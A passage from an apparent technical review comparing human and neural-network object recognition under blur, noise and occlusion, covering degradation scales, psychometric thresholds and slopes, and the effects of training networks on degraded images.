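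The same procedure could produce simulated participants for blurred or noisy photographs, but the random draws would affect the curve more. The classifiers gave the correct animal an average probability of between 97.9 and 99.9% for pure ducks and pure rabbits, so drawing at random barely changes the ends of the curve. With 16 options and a noisy photograph, a classifier may spread its scores over many categories, and the draws would then lower the curve by an amount that depends on the temperature.

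## Choosing a scale of degradation

The same number on the horizontal axis of a psychometric curve can mean different things for a person and a classifier. Experimenters usually plot the software setting used to degrade the images. For example, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) used Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 10 and noise with a standard deviation of up to 200. Such settings make an experiment easy to repeat, but they describe the image file, not what reaches the observer.

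### Blur

In Geirhos and colleagues' laboratory, 256 pixels spanned three degrees of visual angle, so one pixel covered about 0.7 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree) and a 10-pixel blur covered about 7 minutes. At half the viewing distance, the same blur would cover about 14 minutes, but the object would also look twice as large.

A classifier has no viewing distance, so the effect of a blur depends on its size relative to the classifier's input. If the software shrinks a photograph from 448 to 224 pixels wide before the network processes it, a blur of 10 pixels becomes a blur of 5. Stating blur relative to the width of the image is therefore safer, for example in cycles per image, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit across it. A Gaussian blur of σ pixels halves the contrast of stripes at about 0.19 W/σ cycles per image, where W is the width in pixels. With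 σ = 10, this is 4.2 cycles for an image 224 pixels wide and 8.4 for one twice as wide.

*Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* reports enough to convert between these units. Its filters removed detail finer than 8 to 32 cycles per image. The images were 320 pixels wide and spanned four degrees, so the finest remaining stripes had a period of 40 to 10 pixels, or a frequency of 2 to 8 cycles per degree.

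Even with the right units, a person sees an unblurred image file with some blur, because the optics of the eye and the early stages of vision remove fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They found that a Gaussian filter describes the loss reasonably well for images shown for 200 ms. A blur of 2.5 pixels, close to the one that best describes the loss, also made one model's errors most similar to people's.

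Two Gaussian blurs applied in a row are equivalent to a single one whose variance is the sum of theirs. If the eye's own blur is counted as 2.5 pixels, adding 1 pixel of blur to the file raises the total from 2.5 to 2.7 pixels for a person and from 0 to 1 for the classifier. With 10 pixels added, the totals are almost the same, at 10.3 and 10. The two scales therefore differ most for light blur.

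The shape of the blur also matters. *Blur Unblurred* (Strasburger, Bach and Heinrich, 2018) explains that an out-of-focus eye spreads each point of light into a roughly uniform disc rather than a bell-shaped Gaussian spot. The disc's diameter in degrees is about 0.057 × p × D, where p is the pupil's width in millimetres and D is the focusing error in dioptres, the unit of spectacle strength. For a 3.3 mm pupil and an error of half a dioptre, the disc is about 0.1 degrees wide. Under this kind of blur, stripes of a certain fineness vanish, but finer ones reappear with light and dark swapped. Gaussian blur never does this, so a threshold for Gaussian blur does not translate directly into dioptres.

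Experimenters can also simulate defocus on a screen with a disc-shaped filter. *Description and Evaluation of a Visual Acuity Assessment Paradigm* gives a conversion in which the equivalent error in dioptres is inversely proportional to viewing distance. On its display, a disc with a radius of 12 pixels was equivalent to about one dioptre at two metres, and would be equivalent to about half a dioptre at four metres.

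### Noise

Recognition in noise depends on how strong the noise is relative to the image, and many procedures change both. In the noise experiment described earlier, the researchers reduced the image contrast to 30% before adding noise, as *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) explains. Pixel values must lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). At 30% contrast they range only from 0.35 to 0.65, which leaves room for noise of up to ±0.35. Stronger noise pushes some values past the limits, and the software clips these to pure black or white. Clipping affected 17.2% of pixels at w = 0.6 and 44.4% at w = 0.9.

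Clipping makes the noise weaker than its nominal level and changes its spectrum. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their conclusions still hold because the networks were already at chance at w = 0.35, where people still performed above chance. However, the lower end of the human curve lies in the clipped range.

The reduced contrast lowers accuracy even without noise, so images at the zero point of the noise scale are already degraded. At w = 0, people were right on 80.5% of trials and AlexNet on 70.0%. In a separate experiment with full contrast, people scored above 90% and AlexNet 84%.

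Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, use a different scale, the signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR). They mix an image S with a noise pattern N to make the test image T:

T = s S + (1 − s) N

The weight s is the SSNR, which runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the image). The noise has a standard deviation of 42.5 on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, which keeps clipping modest. Lowering the SSNR strengthens the noise and fades the image at the same time. To find the noise that would have the same strength relative to a full-contrast image, one divides by s:

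equivalent noise = 42.5 (1 − s)/s

An SSNR of 0.5 thus corresponds to 42.5 grey levels, and an SSNR of 0.25 corresponds to 127.5. By the same reasoning, w = 0.1 in the other experiment corresponds to about 49 grey levels, or an SSNR of 0.46. These conversions match the ratio of image to noise but not the overall contrast, which also affects some classifiers.

### Occlusion

Covering the same fraction of an image can hide very different amounts of the object. If a cat fills a quarter of a photograph, a cover over 30% of the picture might hide all of the cat or none of it. Measuring the fraction of the cat that is covered helps, though hiding its head probably makes it harder to recognize than hiding the same area of its flank. The size of the covers matters too, because many small ones leave a little of every part visible. Placing the covers at random averages over their positions, but the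 slope of the pooled curve then depends partly on how much the positions differ in difficulty.

One could instead weight each part of the image by its importance. In a second experiment by Jang and colleagues, 20 people watched objects emerge slowly from noise, named them, and then painted over the parts of the image that had helped most. The degradation level could then be the share of the painted area that the cover hides.

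For the networks, the researchers made similar maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an answer back to the pixels that contributed to it. When the images were fairly clear (an SSNR of at least 0.8), a standard network's maps agreed quite well with people's. In stronger noise, only the maps from a network trained on noisy images still did. Weights taken from people might therefore suit some models better than others. It is also unclear how well maps made with noisy images would predict the effect of covering part of an image.

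### What a change of scale does to thresholds and slopes

Suppose observer A has a threshold at an SSNR of 0.25 and observer B at 0.5. These values are close to what Jang and colleagues found in pixel noise for people and standard networks, respectively. Suppose also that both curves have a slope of 3 per unit of SSNR, so that near the threshold an increase of 0.01 adds three percentage points to accuracy.

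Replacing the level x with a new scale u = g(x), where g always increases, doesn't change the images or answers. A threshold at x moves to g(x), so the thresholds keep their order. If g always decreases, as in the conversion from SSNR to equivalent noise, the thresholds swap order, but A still tolerates more damage than B.

The slope follows the chain rule:

dψ/du = (dψ/dx) / g′(x)

On a natural-log axis, g′(x) = 1/x, so we multiply each slope by its own threshold. This gives 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for A and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for B. The table includes two more scales.

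| Scale | Thresholds of A and B | Slopes of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| SSNR | 0.25 and 0.5 | 3 and 3 |
| Natural log of SSNR | −1.39 and −0.69 | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| Square of SSNR | 0.0625 and 0.25 | 6 and 3 |
| Equivalent noise in grey levels | 127.5 and 42.5 | −0.0044 and −0.0176 |

Depending on the scale, B's curve is as steep as A's, twice as steep, half as steep or four times as steep. None of these scales is unreasonable; the square, for example, measures the power of the image signal instead of its amplitude. A claim that people's accuracy falls more gradually than a model's therefore needs a stated scale, unless the two thresholds coincide, because a change of scale then multiplies both slopes by the same factor. Changing the unit, such as from pixels to minutes of arc, also leaves the comparison unchanged if the same conversion applies to both observers.

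Plotting blur on a logarithmic axis lets one compare the slopes of a person's and a classifier's curves without converting between their units. Pixels, minutes of arc and fractions of the image width differ only by constant factors, and on a log axis a constant factor shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. However, an intact image can't be plotted on this axis, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and the eye's own blur is not a constant factor, so it can change the slope.

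Comparisons between two kinds of damage are less reliable, even for thresholds. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of adding noise would give somewhat different SSNR levels for their two types of noise, but they expect the differences between people and networks to remain. Stretching the scale for one type of noise does indeed preserve the order of thresholds within that type, but it can change which of the two types counts as harder for an observer.

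### Numbered severity levels

Thresholds keep their order only if the scale's levels are in order, and the severity levels of common benchmarks are not always in order. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied 59 kinds of degradation from three collections to photographs. They measured the damage at each of the five severity levels with PSNR, which compares pixels; SSIM, which compares local structure; and LPIPS, which compares features computed by a neural network.

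Two of the collections include a degradation called "Gaussian Blur". At level 3, the ImageNet-C version has an LPIPS of 0.402, while the version from a set designed for judging image quality has 0.161. The ImageNet-C version is also stronger by PSNR, but it is weaker by one minus SSIM, at 0.015 against 0.081. This reversal may partly be an artefact of the calculation, because the one-minus-SSIM values for ImageNet-C look oddly low. Even its strongest Gaussian noise has a value of only 0.067, less than half that of its lightest fog.

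The steps within one version are uneven as well. In the ImageNet-C version of Gaussian blur, LPIPS rises by 0.145 from level 1 to level 2 but only by 0.060 from level 3 to level 4, so a slope "per level" has no fixed meaning. For the colour-saturation corruption, level 3 is milder than level 2 on all three measures. An observer's accuracy could then fall and rise again along the axis even if it declined steadily with the actual damage.

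These measures cannot simply replace the levels. Becker and colleagues describe them as measures of distortion, not of task difficulty. They also would not help with occlusion here, because two of the occlusion-type distortions score zero damage at every level. Either the software left the images almost unchanged or the measures failed to detect the change.

### A scale built on visual information

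Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, wanted a scale that reflects how much an image has changed for a human viewer. They start from visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality. VIF splits the original and the damaged image into bands of coarse and fine detail and treats the visual system as a channel that adds noise to each band. It then estimates how much information gets through from the damaged image, as a share of what gets through from the original. The visual change is

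Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF)

Δv is 0 for an intact image and 1 when all the visual information is gone. VIF can exceed 1 if a change improves the image, in which case Δv is 0.

Δv is calculated for each image, so it can account for differences between images that a software setting does not. For example, the same increase in brightness may hide the object in a bright photograph and reveal it in a dark one.

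To measure how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers, Shen and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. They did the same for their own test images, whose software settings they had picked at random from the full range.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C (% covered) | Shen and colleagues (% covered) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
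| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |

For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images in the lighter half of the scale (Δv below 0.5). Their own set has gaps for shot noise because its strength grows exponentially with the software setting, so evenly spaced settings rarely produce slight damage.

Images with the same Δv, such as 0.7, may be easy to recognize under one type of corruption and hard under another. Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers to corrupted images from an online crowd of 7,718 people, using the same 16 categories and 200 ms exposure as the laboratory experiments. Human accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly after a turning point, but the turning points and the slopes beyond them differed between types of corruption. The scale worked better within families of corruption. The curves for four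 types of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five types of blur.

Equal steps in Δv also don't add equal difficulty. In uniform noise, people's accuracy began to drop quickly only at a Δv of about 0.8. If Gaussian noise is similar, as the matching curves suggest, people's accuracy hardly falls over much of the range that ImageNet-C leaves out. Images from that part of the range would help little in estimating the human threshold, but they could still reveal a model that fails early.

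Δv depends only on the two image files, so it cannot reflect viewing distance, which participants at home could choose. It is also limited to changes in pixel values, so it does not apply to rotation or stretching. Because it measures information about the whole picture, it does not account for which part a cover hides. It needs no recognition data, which is a great advantage because the human curve can then take any shape.

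### A scale built on human accuracy

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, go a step further and define the degradation level by how badly people perform. They use human data for 14 types of distortion from the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. Each accuracy a is first converted into a logit, l = ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100%. The score of a condition, meaning one type of distortion at one level, is

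Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

This Δ is unrelated to Δv. For undistorted images, the mean logit is 2.14, or about 89% correct, and the standard deviation is 0.28. If people are right half the time in some condition, the logit is 0 and the score is (0 − 2.14)/0.28 ≈ −7.6. Guessing among 16 categories gives a score of about −17.3.

The score puts very different kinds of degradation on one axis. A blur of 5 pixels, for example, is about as hard as a certain filter that keeps only fine detail. The score also corrects distortion scales whose zero point is misleading. Seven of the 65 conditions did not differ significantly from undistorted images. They included a blur of 1 pixel, as expected if the eye's own blur hides it, but not the noise condition with w = 0, which is consistent with its reduced contrast making images harder to recognize.

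Xu and colleagues then fitted the distribution of scores with a sum of bell curves. Four curves gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, and they treat these as four regimes:

- Reference: undistorted images and some with slight damage
- Near: a moderate loss of accuracy
- Far: a transitional range in which accuracy falls at different rates for different distortions
- Extreme: human accuracy at chance

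Xu and colleagues leave the extreme regime out when comparing models with people, because errors there carry little information about how anyone recognises objects. That seems sensible, but the other boundaries between regimes are less certain. They depend on which levels the original experimenters happened to test, and Xu and colleagues note that the far regime is sparsely sampled. Testing more conditions in the gaps could move the boundaries or change the number of regimes. However, people's errors give the grouping some independent support, since they were more alike within a regime than within a type of distortion.

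For matching curves, the score has a serious drawback. Solving the formula for human accuracy gives

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2.14 + 0.28 Δ)))

Apart from small effects of averaging, the human curve for every distortion is this logistic curve, with 50% correct at −7.6 and a slope there of 0.07 per unit. The curves for blur and noise would coincide even if the two distortions affected people very differently. The choice of axis fixes the shape of the human curve in advance, so the shape cannot be evidence of anything. Using one group of people to set the axis and another to draw the curve would show how much people differ, but the expected shape would stay the same.

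A model's curve on this axis still shows how accurate the model is where people reach 75%, 50% or 25%. But some differences from the human curve arise automatically, especially when researchers sort individual images by difficulty. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, defined difficulty by human performance and found that networks beat people on hard images but fell short on easy ones. Suppose that people score 90% on one half of a set and 10% on the other, while a model fails on different images and scores 50% on both halves. The model seems better on hard images and worse on easy ones, although people and the model both average 50% overall. If researchers sorted the images by the model's performance instead, people would show the same pattern.

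The human-difficulty score is therefore better suited to choosing conditions of similar difficulty, for example before comparing the errors that people and models make. Testing whether a model's curve has the same shape as people's requires an axis that does not depend on the answers of people or the model.

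## Thresholds of people and models under noise, blur and occlusion

The threshold is the stimulus level at which a psychometric curve reaches a chosen level of performance, usually either the midpoint of F or 50% correct. On a fixed scale of degradation, it is a single number for how much degradation an observer can tolerate. Two observers with the same threshold under one definition can have different thresholds under the other.

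### The midpoint of F and 50% correct

For a logistic function, the midpoint of F is the parameter α, whatever the guess rate and the lapse rate. To find where 50% correct lies on F, we set ψ = 0.5 in the formula for the curve and solve for F:

F = (0.5 − γ) / (1 − γ − λ)

With 16 categories and a lapse rate of 0.02, this gives the F ≈ 0.48 mentioned earlier. A model with a lapse rate of 0.16, roughly what AlexNet's 84% accuracy on full-contrast photographs suggests, reaches 50% correct only at F = 0.4375/0.7775 ≈ 0.56. The model therefore needs a clearer image to reach 50%, even if noise affects both observers in the same way.

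The table shows the size of this effect for three invented observers. All three have the same logistic F, with α = 0.30 and β = 0.05 on the SSNR scale, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the image alone.

| Lapse rate | Threshold at midpoint of F | Threshold at 50% correct | Threshold at 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.300 | 0.295 | 0.371 |
| 0.16 | 0.300 | 0.313 | 0.446 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.339 | never reached |

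An observer that makes more errors on clear images appears less tolerant of noise, and this effect grows as the required percentage correct rises. The last column is useful to someone who needs a classifier to be right 80% of the time in fog, but the midpoint is a better measure of how noise itself affects recognition. Most comparisons of people with models use a fixed percentage, so small differences in thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing how the observers did on clear images.

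### Twenty people and eight networks in two kinds of noise

Jang and colleagues measured noise thresholds for 20 people and eight networks in 2021. The people took part in two sessions, one for each of two kinds of noise, and half started with each kind. In each session they saw 800 greyscale photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories such as bison, owl, jeep and teapot. Each photograph appeared for 200 ms at one of ten SSNR levels between 0.05 and 0.75, with 80 trials per level, and the observer then picked a category on a keyboard.

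The networks were AlexNet, five versions of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all designed between 2012 and 2015, so the results describe models of that period. Each network received all 800 photographs at 20 levels. The researchers took the highest of the 16 scores as the network's answer. Each answer corresponded to a single ImageNet category, so they did not need to add or average scores within groups.

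In pixel noise, every pixel gets its own random value, as on an untuned television. For the other kind of noise, the researchers measured the average contrast of the 800 photographs at each level of coarseness and generated random patterns to match. Neighbouring pixels in these patterns have similar values, and the patterns look like clouds. The researchers fitted a logistic function to each observer's results and took the SSNR at 50% correct as the threshold. A lower threshold means that the observer can tolerate more noise.

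| | Pixel noise | Spatially correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People had much lower thresholds than the networks in both pixel noise and correlated noise. The networks matched people on noise-free images, so errors on clear images cannot explain a gap this large. People found correlated noise harder than pixel noise, whereas seven of the eight networks did worse in pixel noise.

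### Why the reversal says more than the gap

A gap between people and networks in one kind of noise can have many causes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, through the optics of the eye, and they could get tired or improve with practice. The networks had trained on a million photographs, almost none of them noisy. Most such differences would move both of an observer's thresholds in the same direction, without changing which kind of noise was harder. But the harder kind for people was the easier kind for networks, which suggests that they were using the images differently. Averaging the two thresholds gives 0.285 for people and 0.49 for networks, which hides this reversal and makes the networks look merely less robust.

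Jang and colleagues had not expected pixel noise to be the harder kind for networks, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces it. Averaging over a block of four by four pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter and leaves large shapes almost intact. Averaging hardly reduces correlated noise, because neighbouring pixels deviate in the same direction. The networks' filters could in principle do this kind of averaging, but they had apparently not learned to from training on clear photographs. People found pixel noise easier than correlated noise, and brain scans of eight people were consistent with this. At an SSNR of 0.4, the researchers could identify the object from activity in early visual areas more accurately in pixel noise than in correlated noise.

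However, which kind of noise is harder for an observer depends on how strong the researchers made each kind, and they did not match the two for contrast. At a threshold s, the ratio of noise to image is (1 − s)/s. People tolerated a ratio of 2.9 in pixel noise and 2.2 in correlated noise, while the networks tolerated 0.87 in pixel noise and 1.24 in correlated noise. Halving the contrast of the correlated patterns would have doubled the ratios for correlated noise to 4.3 for people and 2.5 for networks, so both would have found pixel noise harder.

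People tolerated 3.4 times as much pixel noise as the networks did, but only 1.75 times as much correlated noise. Ignoring clipping, doubling or halving the contrast of either kind of noise leaves both ratios unchanged. So the networks were particularly vulnerable to pixel noise, but the crossing of the thresholds is less certain because it depends on the contrast.

Thresholds also depend on what observers have to recognise. In *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance for humans*, Jeon, Parde and Tong (2024) added the same pixel noise to photographs of ten celebrities. People's threshold was 0.17 for these faces, against 0.26 for objects. A version of AlexNet trained on faces had a threshold of 0.25, against about 0.5 for networks recognising objects. By the ratio used above, people tolerated 2.8 times as much noise as the networks when recognising objects,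 but only 1.6 times as much when recognising faces. Jeon and colleagues note that face recognition relies more on coarse structure, which pixel noise damages less.

### Training networks on noisy images

Jang and colleagues then trained VGG-19 on noisy photographs to see whether this would make it perform more like people. They first used one noise level at a time. Noisier training images moved the curve further towards low SSNR, so the network tolerated more noise, but its accuracy on clear images fell, which meant a higher lapse rate. Mixing clear and noisy photographs avoided most of this loss. The mixture worked best when the noisy photographs had an SSNR of 0.2. At 0.1 the task became too hard and the network learned less.

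The final version was trained on clear photographs and on both kinds of noise, with SSNR levels from 0.2 to 0.99. On new photographs, it had a lower threshold than all 20 people and all eight original networks in both kinds of noise. It also did better in pixel noise than in correlated noise, as people did.

This match in order is interesting because the training covered the same range of SSNR for both kinds of noise and so didn't specify which should be easier. But the match may not reveal much about human vision, because any observer that has learned to combine information from neighbouring pixels should find independent noise easier to remove. The human order could then reflect experience with noise rather than a specifically human way of seeing.

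To see where in the network the change took place, the researchers calculated each layer's threshold, the SSNR at which its activity for a noisy image had a correlation of 0.5 with its activity for the clear original. The standard and noise-trained networks were similar in the first few layers. In the standard network, the threshold then rose from layer to layer, meaning that the noise disrupted later layers more. In the noise-trained network, the threshold for pixel noise fell by about 0.017 per layer, so each layer removed some of the noise. For correlated noise, it fell by only 0.002 per layer.

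A network trained on one of the two kinds of noise improved mainly on that kind. But training on pixel noise also helped with salt-and-pepper noise, and training on correlated noise helped with images stripped of their coarse structure, though it made blurred images somewhat harder to classify. A noise-trained network beat the standard one on 102 photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog, while the two did equally well on 102 clear photographs of vehicles.

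Thompson (2021), in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, notes that an experiment with only two kinds of noise is poorly suited to questions about generalisation. Earlier work had found pairs of distortions that look very similar to human observers, yet training a network on one did not help it with the other. Thompson concludes that biases these networks lack probably help people cope with new distortions. A match between human and network thresholds is therefore weaker evidence of human-like vision when the network has trained on that kind of noise than when the noise is new to it.

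### Thresholds for single images

A model's threshold for a whole set of photographs may match people's even if the model misclassifies different photographs than people do. Thresholds for individual images allow a stricter test of whether the model and people recognise the same images through heavy noise.

The human data come from the experiment with slowly emerging objects described earlier. Jang and colleagues recruited another 20 people for it and used the same 800 photographs in pixel noise. The SSNR rose by 0.025 every 400 ms until the observer pressed a key and named the object. Observers earned points that determined part of their pay. A correct answer earned up to 200 points at the start and only six if the observer waited for the clear image, and a wrong answer earned nothing. People were right 90.3% of the time. The human threshold for an image was the average SSNR at which those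 who named it correctly stopped the sequence.

For the networks, the researchers combined each photograph with 50 noise patterns at each of 20 noise levels, for 1,000 presentations per image. They fitted a logistic function to the results for each image and took the SSNR at 90% correct as the threshold, choosing 90% to match people's accuracy. Some images had no usable threshold, either because the network never reached 90% or because it was biased towards the image's category even in pure noise. This left 723 images for the standard network and 716 for the noise-trained one.

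The standard network's thresholds correlated with people's at 0.24, and the noise-trained network's at 0.53. Both are far below 0.94, the correlation between the average thresholds of two groups of ten made by randomly splitting the 20 people.

The value of 0.94 is a demanding benchmark because averaging over ten people removes most individual quirks. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61 between two individuals, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to that of its parts. One person would correlate at about 0.76 with the average of ten others. At 0.53, the noise-trained network still predicted the group less well than a typical person would, even though its thresholds, each based on 1,000 presentations, contained little random error.

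People and networks also had different tasks. A person's threshold depends partly on how willing they are to risk a wrong answer and on how long they take to decide and press a key, since the image keeps getting clearer in the meantime. If these factors shift all thresholds by the same amount, the correlation does not change. It would fall if people hesitated longer over some images than others for reasons unrelated to visibility.

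In May 2026, Parde, Zhao and Tong extended the method to blur in *Better Models Through Worse Images*. Twenty people watched the 800 photographs emerge from blur, and another 20 watched them emerge from noise. The researchers trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on clear images, blur, two kinds of pixel noise, or simulated snow, fog and rain. A network's threshold for an image was the highest level of degradation at which it still gave the right answer. Under this last-success rule, a network can have a high threshold even if it failed at some milder level.

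Every network trained on degraded images correlated better with human thresholds than the networks trained on clear images. The noise-trained networks correlated best, and blur training also helped substantially. Training on simulated weather improved robustness less, seemingly because it degraded the images less, since networks trained on mild noise did about as poorly. Parde and colleagues suggest that strongly degraded images may be important for developing human-like vision. However, both network architectures are more than ten years old, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to models trained on much larger and more varied image collections.

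### Noise in one frequency band at a time

Pixel noise disturbs coarse and fine detail at once. To find out which an observer relies on, researchers can restrict the noise to a narrow band of spatial frequencies and measure a threshold for each band. If a little noise in a band prevents recognition, the observer relies on the information in that band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues measured these thresholds in 14 people and 76 networks (*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, 2023).

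The researchers converted photographs from the usual 16 categories to grey, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise in one of seven bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its upper limit was twice its lower limit. The noise had four strengths, each double the one before. People took part online and could look at each image for as long as they liked. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities across the seven bands and used the curve's width at half its height as the width of the observer's channel, the range of detail that the observer uses.

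The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, similar to the width earlier experiments found for letters and simple striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to 5.98 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes calculated to mislead the network, made networks more resistant to such changes but widened their channels further.

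A wide channel means noise in very fine or very coarse detail disturbs the network but not people. This fits the networks' poor performance on images with pixel noise, which has most of its power in fine detail. It does not fully explain the results for the two kinds of noise, because a wide channel should also make a network more sensitive to coarse patterns.

A width of 1.0 octave is only approximate, because the bands were an octave apart and the noise strengths differed by factors of two. The 50% criterion may also have exaggerated the difference between people and networks. If a network gets 60% right at low contrast without any noise and a person gets 95%, the formula at the start of the section gives F = 0.81 for the network and 0.49 for the person at 50% correct. The network therefore falls below the threshold after losing about a fifth of its range, whereas the person has to lose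 half. Bands that disturb the network only slightly would then count as part of its channel. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the same effect may explain some of the widening. Measuring thresholds at the midpoint of F would show how much.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. In *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) tested whether a wide channel is instead an advantage because it uses more of the information in the image. They compared 18 networks with ideal observers, calculations that make the best possible use of the information. The networks' channels were about two octaves wide on average. The ideal observers used an even wider range, which extended down to the coarsest detail. In noise with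 equal power at all frequencies, the ideal observers' thresholds were also orders of magnitude lower than the networks'. So the narrow human channel is not the best one for the task, and a network that copied it would become more like people but not necessarily more accurate.

### Blur

Fewer studies have measured blur thresholds for people and networks on the same pictures. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, asked 14 people and four networks whether pictures showed an animal or a vehicle. They used 576 pictures, each visible for 800 ms. The researchers removed fine detail from some pictures (low-pass filtering, a form of blur) and coarse structure from others (high-pass filtering). In a third group, they mixed each image's phase with random phase, which displaces edges and shapes.

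The researchers replaced the last layer of each network with new layers for the two-way choice, trained these first and then retrained the whole network. They fitted Weibull functions and took the threshold at 80% correct, which corresponds to F ≈ 0.63 with two options and few lapses. They tested people at four levels of each degradation and the networks at 15.

| | Low-pass (lower is better) | High-pass (higher is better) | Random phase (higher is better) |
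|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.43 | 6.02 | 58.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | 4.14 | 3.73 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.33 | 3.49 | 41.9 |
| VGG-16 | 4.38 | 3.83 | 37.0 |
| AlexNet | 5.12 | 3.45 | 33.7 |

The table in the original gives no units. The first two columns make sense as base-2 logarithms of the cut-off frequency in cycles per image, because the human thresholds then fall within the range the researchers tested. On this reading, people needed no detail finer than about 11 cycles per image, while the networks needed detail as fine as 18 to 35 cycles. The 95% interval for people's blur threshold was 3.22 to 3.61, so all four networks were clearly worse. The gap between people and networks was 0.7 to 1.7 octaves for blur and more than two octaves for high-pass filtering.

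De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the networks had trouble with high-pass images because coarse structure is much stronger than fine detail in ordinary photographs. The early stages of human vision even out this imbalance. When the researchers did the same to the networks' images before training and testing, the high-pass thresholds rose to between 4.43 and 5.25, closer to people's. However, the blur thresholds got worse, at between 4.59 and 6.37, and moved further from people's. An average over both kinds of damage would partly conceal these opposite effects.

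Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight networks on three sets of images with different amounts of blur. The first contained only clear images. In the second, 69% were clear and most of the rest were slightly blurred, a mix based on eye-tracking recordings of people doing everyday things such as making a sandwich. The third used blurs of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, on images 224 pixels wide. Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 types of corruption, including several kinds of noise, but did little for fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. Strong blur often helped more than weak blur.

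The blur-trained networks also came closer to people in their accuracy and in the answers they gave across 17 sets of human data. Only one of these sets involved blur, so this is evidence of a general improvement, not of a matching blur threshold. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* made a more direct comparison by testing people and networks on the same 1,600 images at several levels of blur. The network trained only on clear images lost accuracy sharply as the blur increased.

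Parde and colleagues found that training networks on blurred images made them more tolerant of both blur and noise, while training on noisy images helped a great deal with noise but only modestly with blur. One likely reason is that blur training teaches a network to use coarse shapes, which also survive pixel noise, whereas learning to average out pixel noise does not help much when there is no fine detail left.

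### Occlusion

An occlusion threshold is the share of the image or object that must remain visible. The size and shape of the covers can matter as much as the area they hide, so a threshold measured with one type of cover may not apply to another.

Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, tested recognition of partly covered objects using nine types of cover, eight computer-generated and one based on the outlines of real objects. Thirty people saw 752 photographs for 100 ms each, with between 10 and 80% of the image visible, and chose among eight categories. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy for each type and colour of cover. They then trained separate copies of the network CORnet-S on intact photographs, photographs with artificial covers, or photographs covered by the shapes of natural objects,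 either in a plain colour or with their original texture.

All three kinds of occlusion training raised the network's accuracy, but they differed in how well the network matched people's pattern of accuracy across the conditions. Training with artificial covers had no significant effect on this match. Natural shapes improved it, and natural textures improved it further. The best version explained only half of the variance that a model could explain, given the noise in the human data.

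Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition*, found that training with artificial covers made networks agree more with people on individual images but match them less well across types of cover, while training with natural covers improved both measures. According to *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks*, which also included transformers, networks trained on artificial covers remained vulnerable to natural ones. A good threshold for black patches therefore does not reliably predict how well a model will recognize objects behind natural covers, such as a car behind a hedge.

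Studies using more realistic scenes have mostly reported accuracy at a few levels of occlusion. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and Yuille, 2019) tested people and networks on targets mostly covered by unrelated real objects. *Are deep learning models robust to partial object occlusion in visual recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2026) sorted photographs into three groups: no occlusion, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half hidden. In the second study, vision transformers did only modestly worse than people, and models had the most trouble with covers that have holes, such as fences and leaves. Three groups are too few to fit a curve, and the human benchmark relied on the highest-scoring participants, so it represents what attentive people can do rather than the average.

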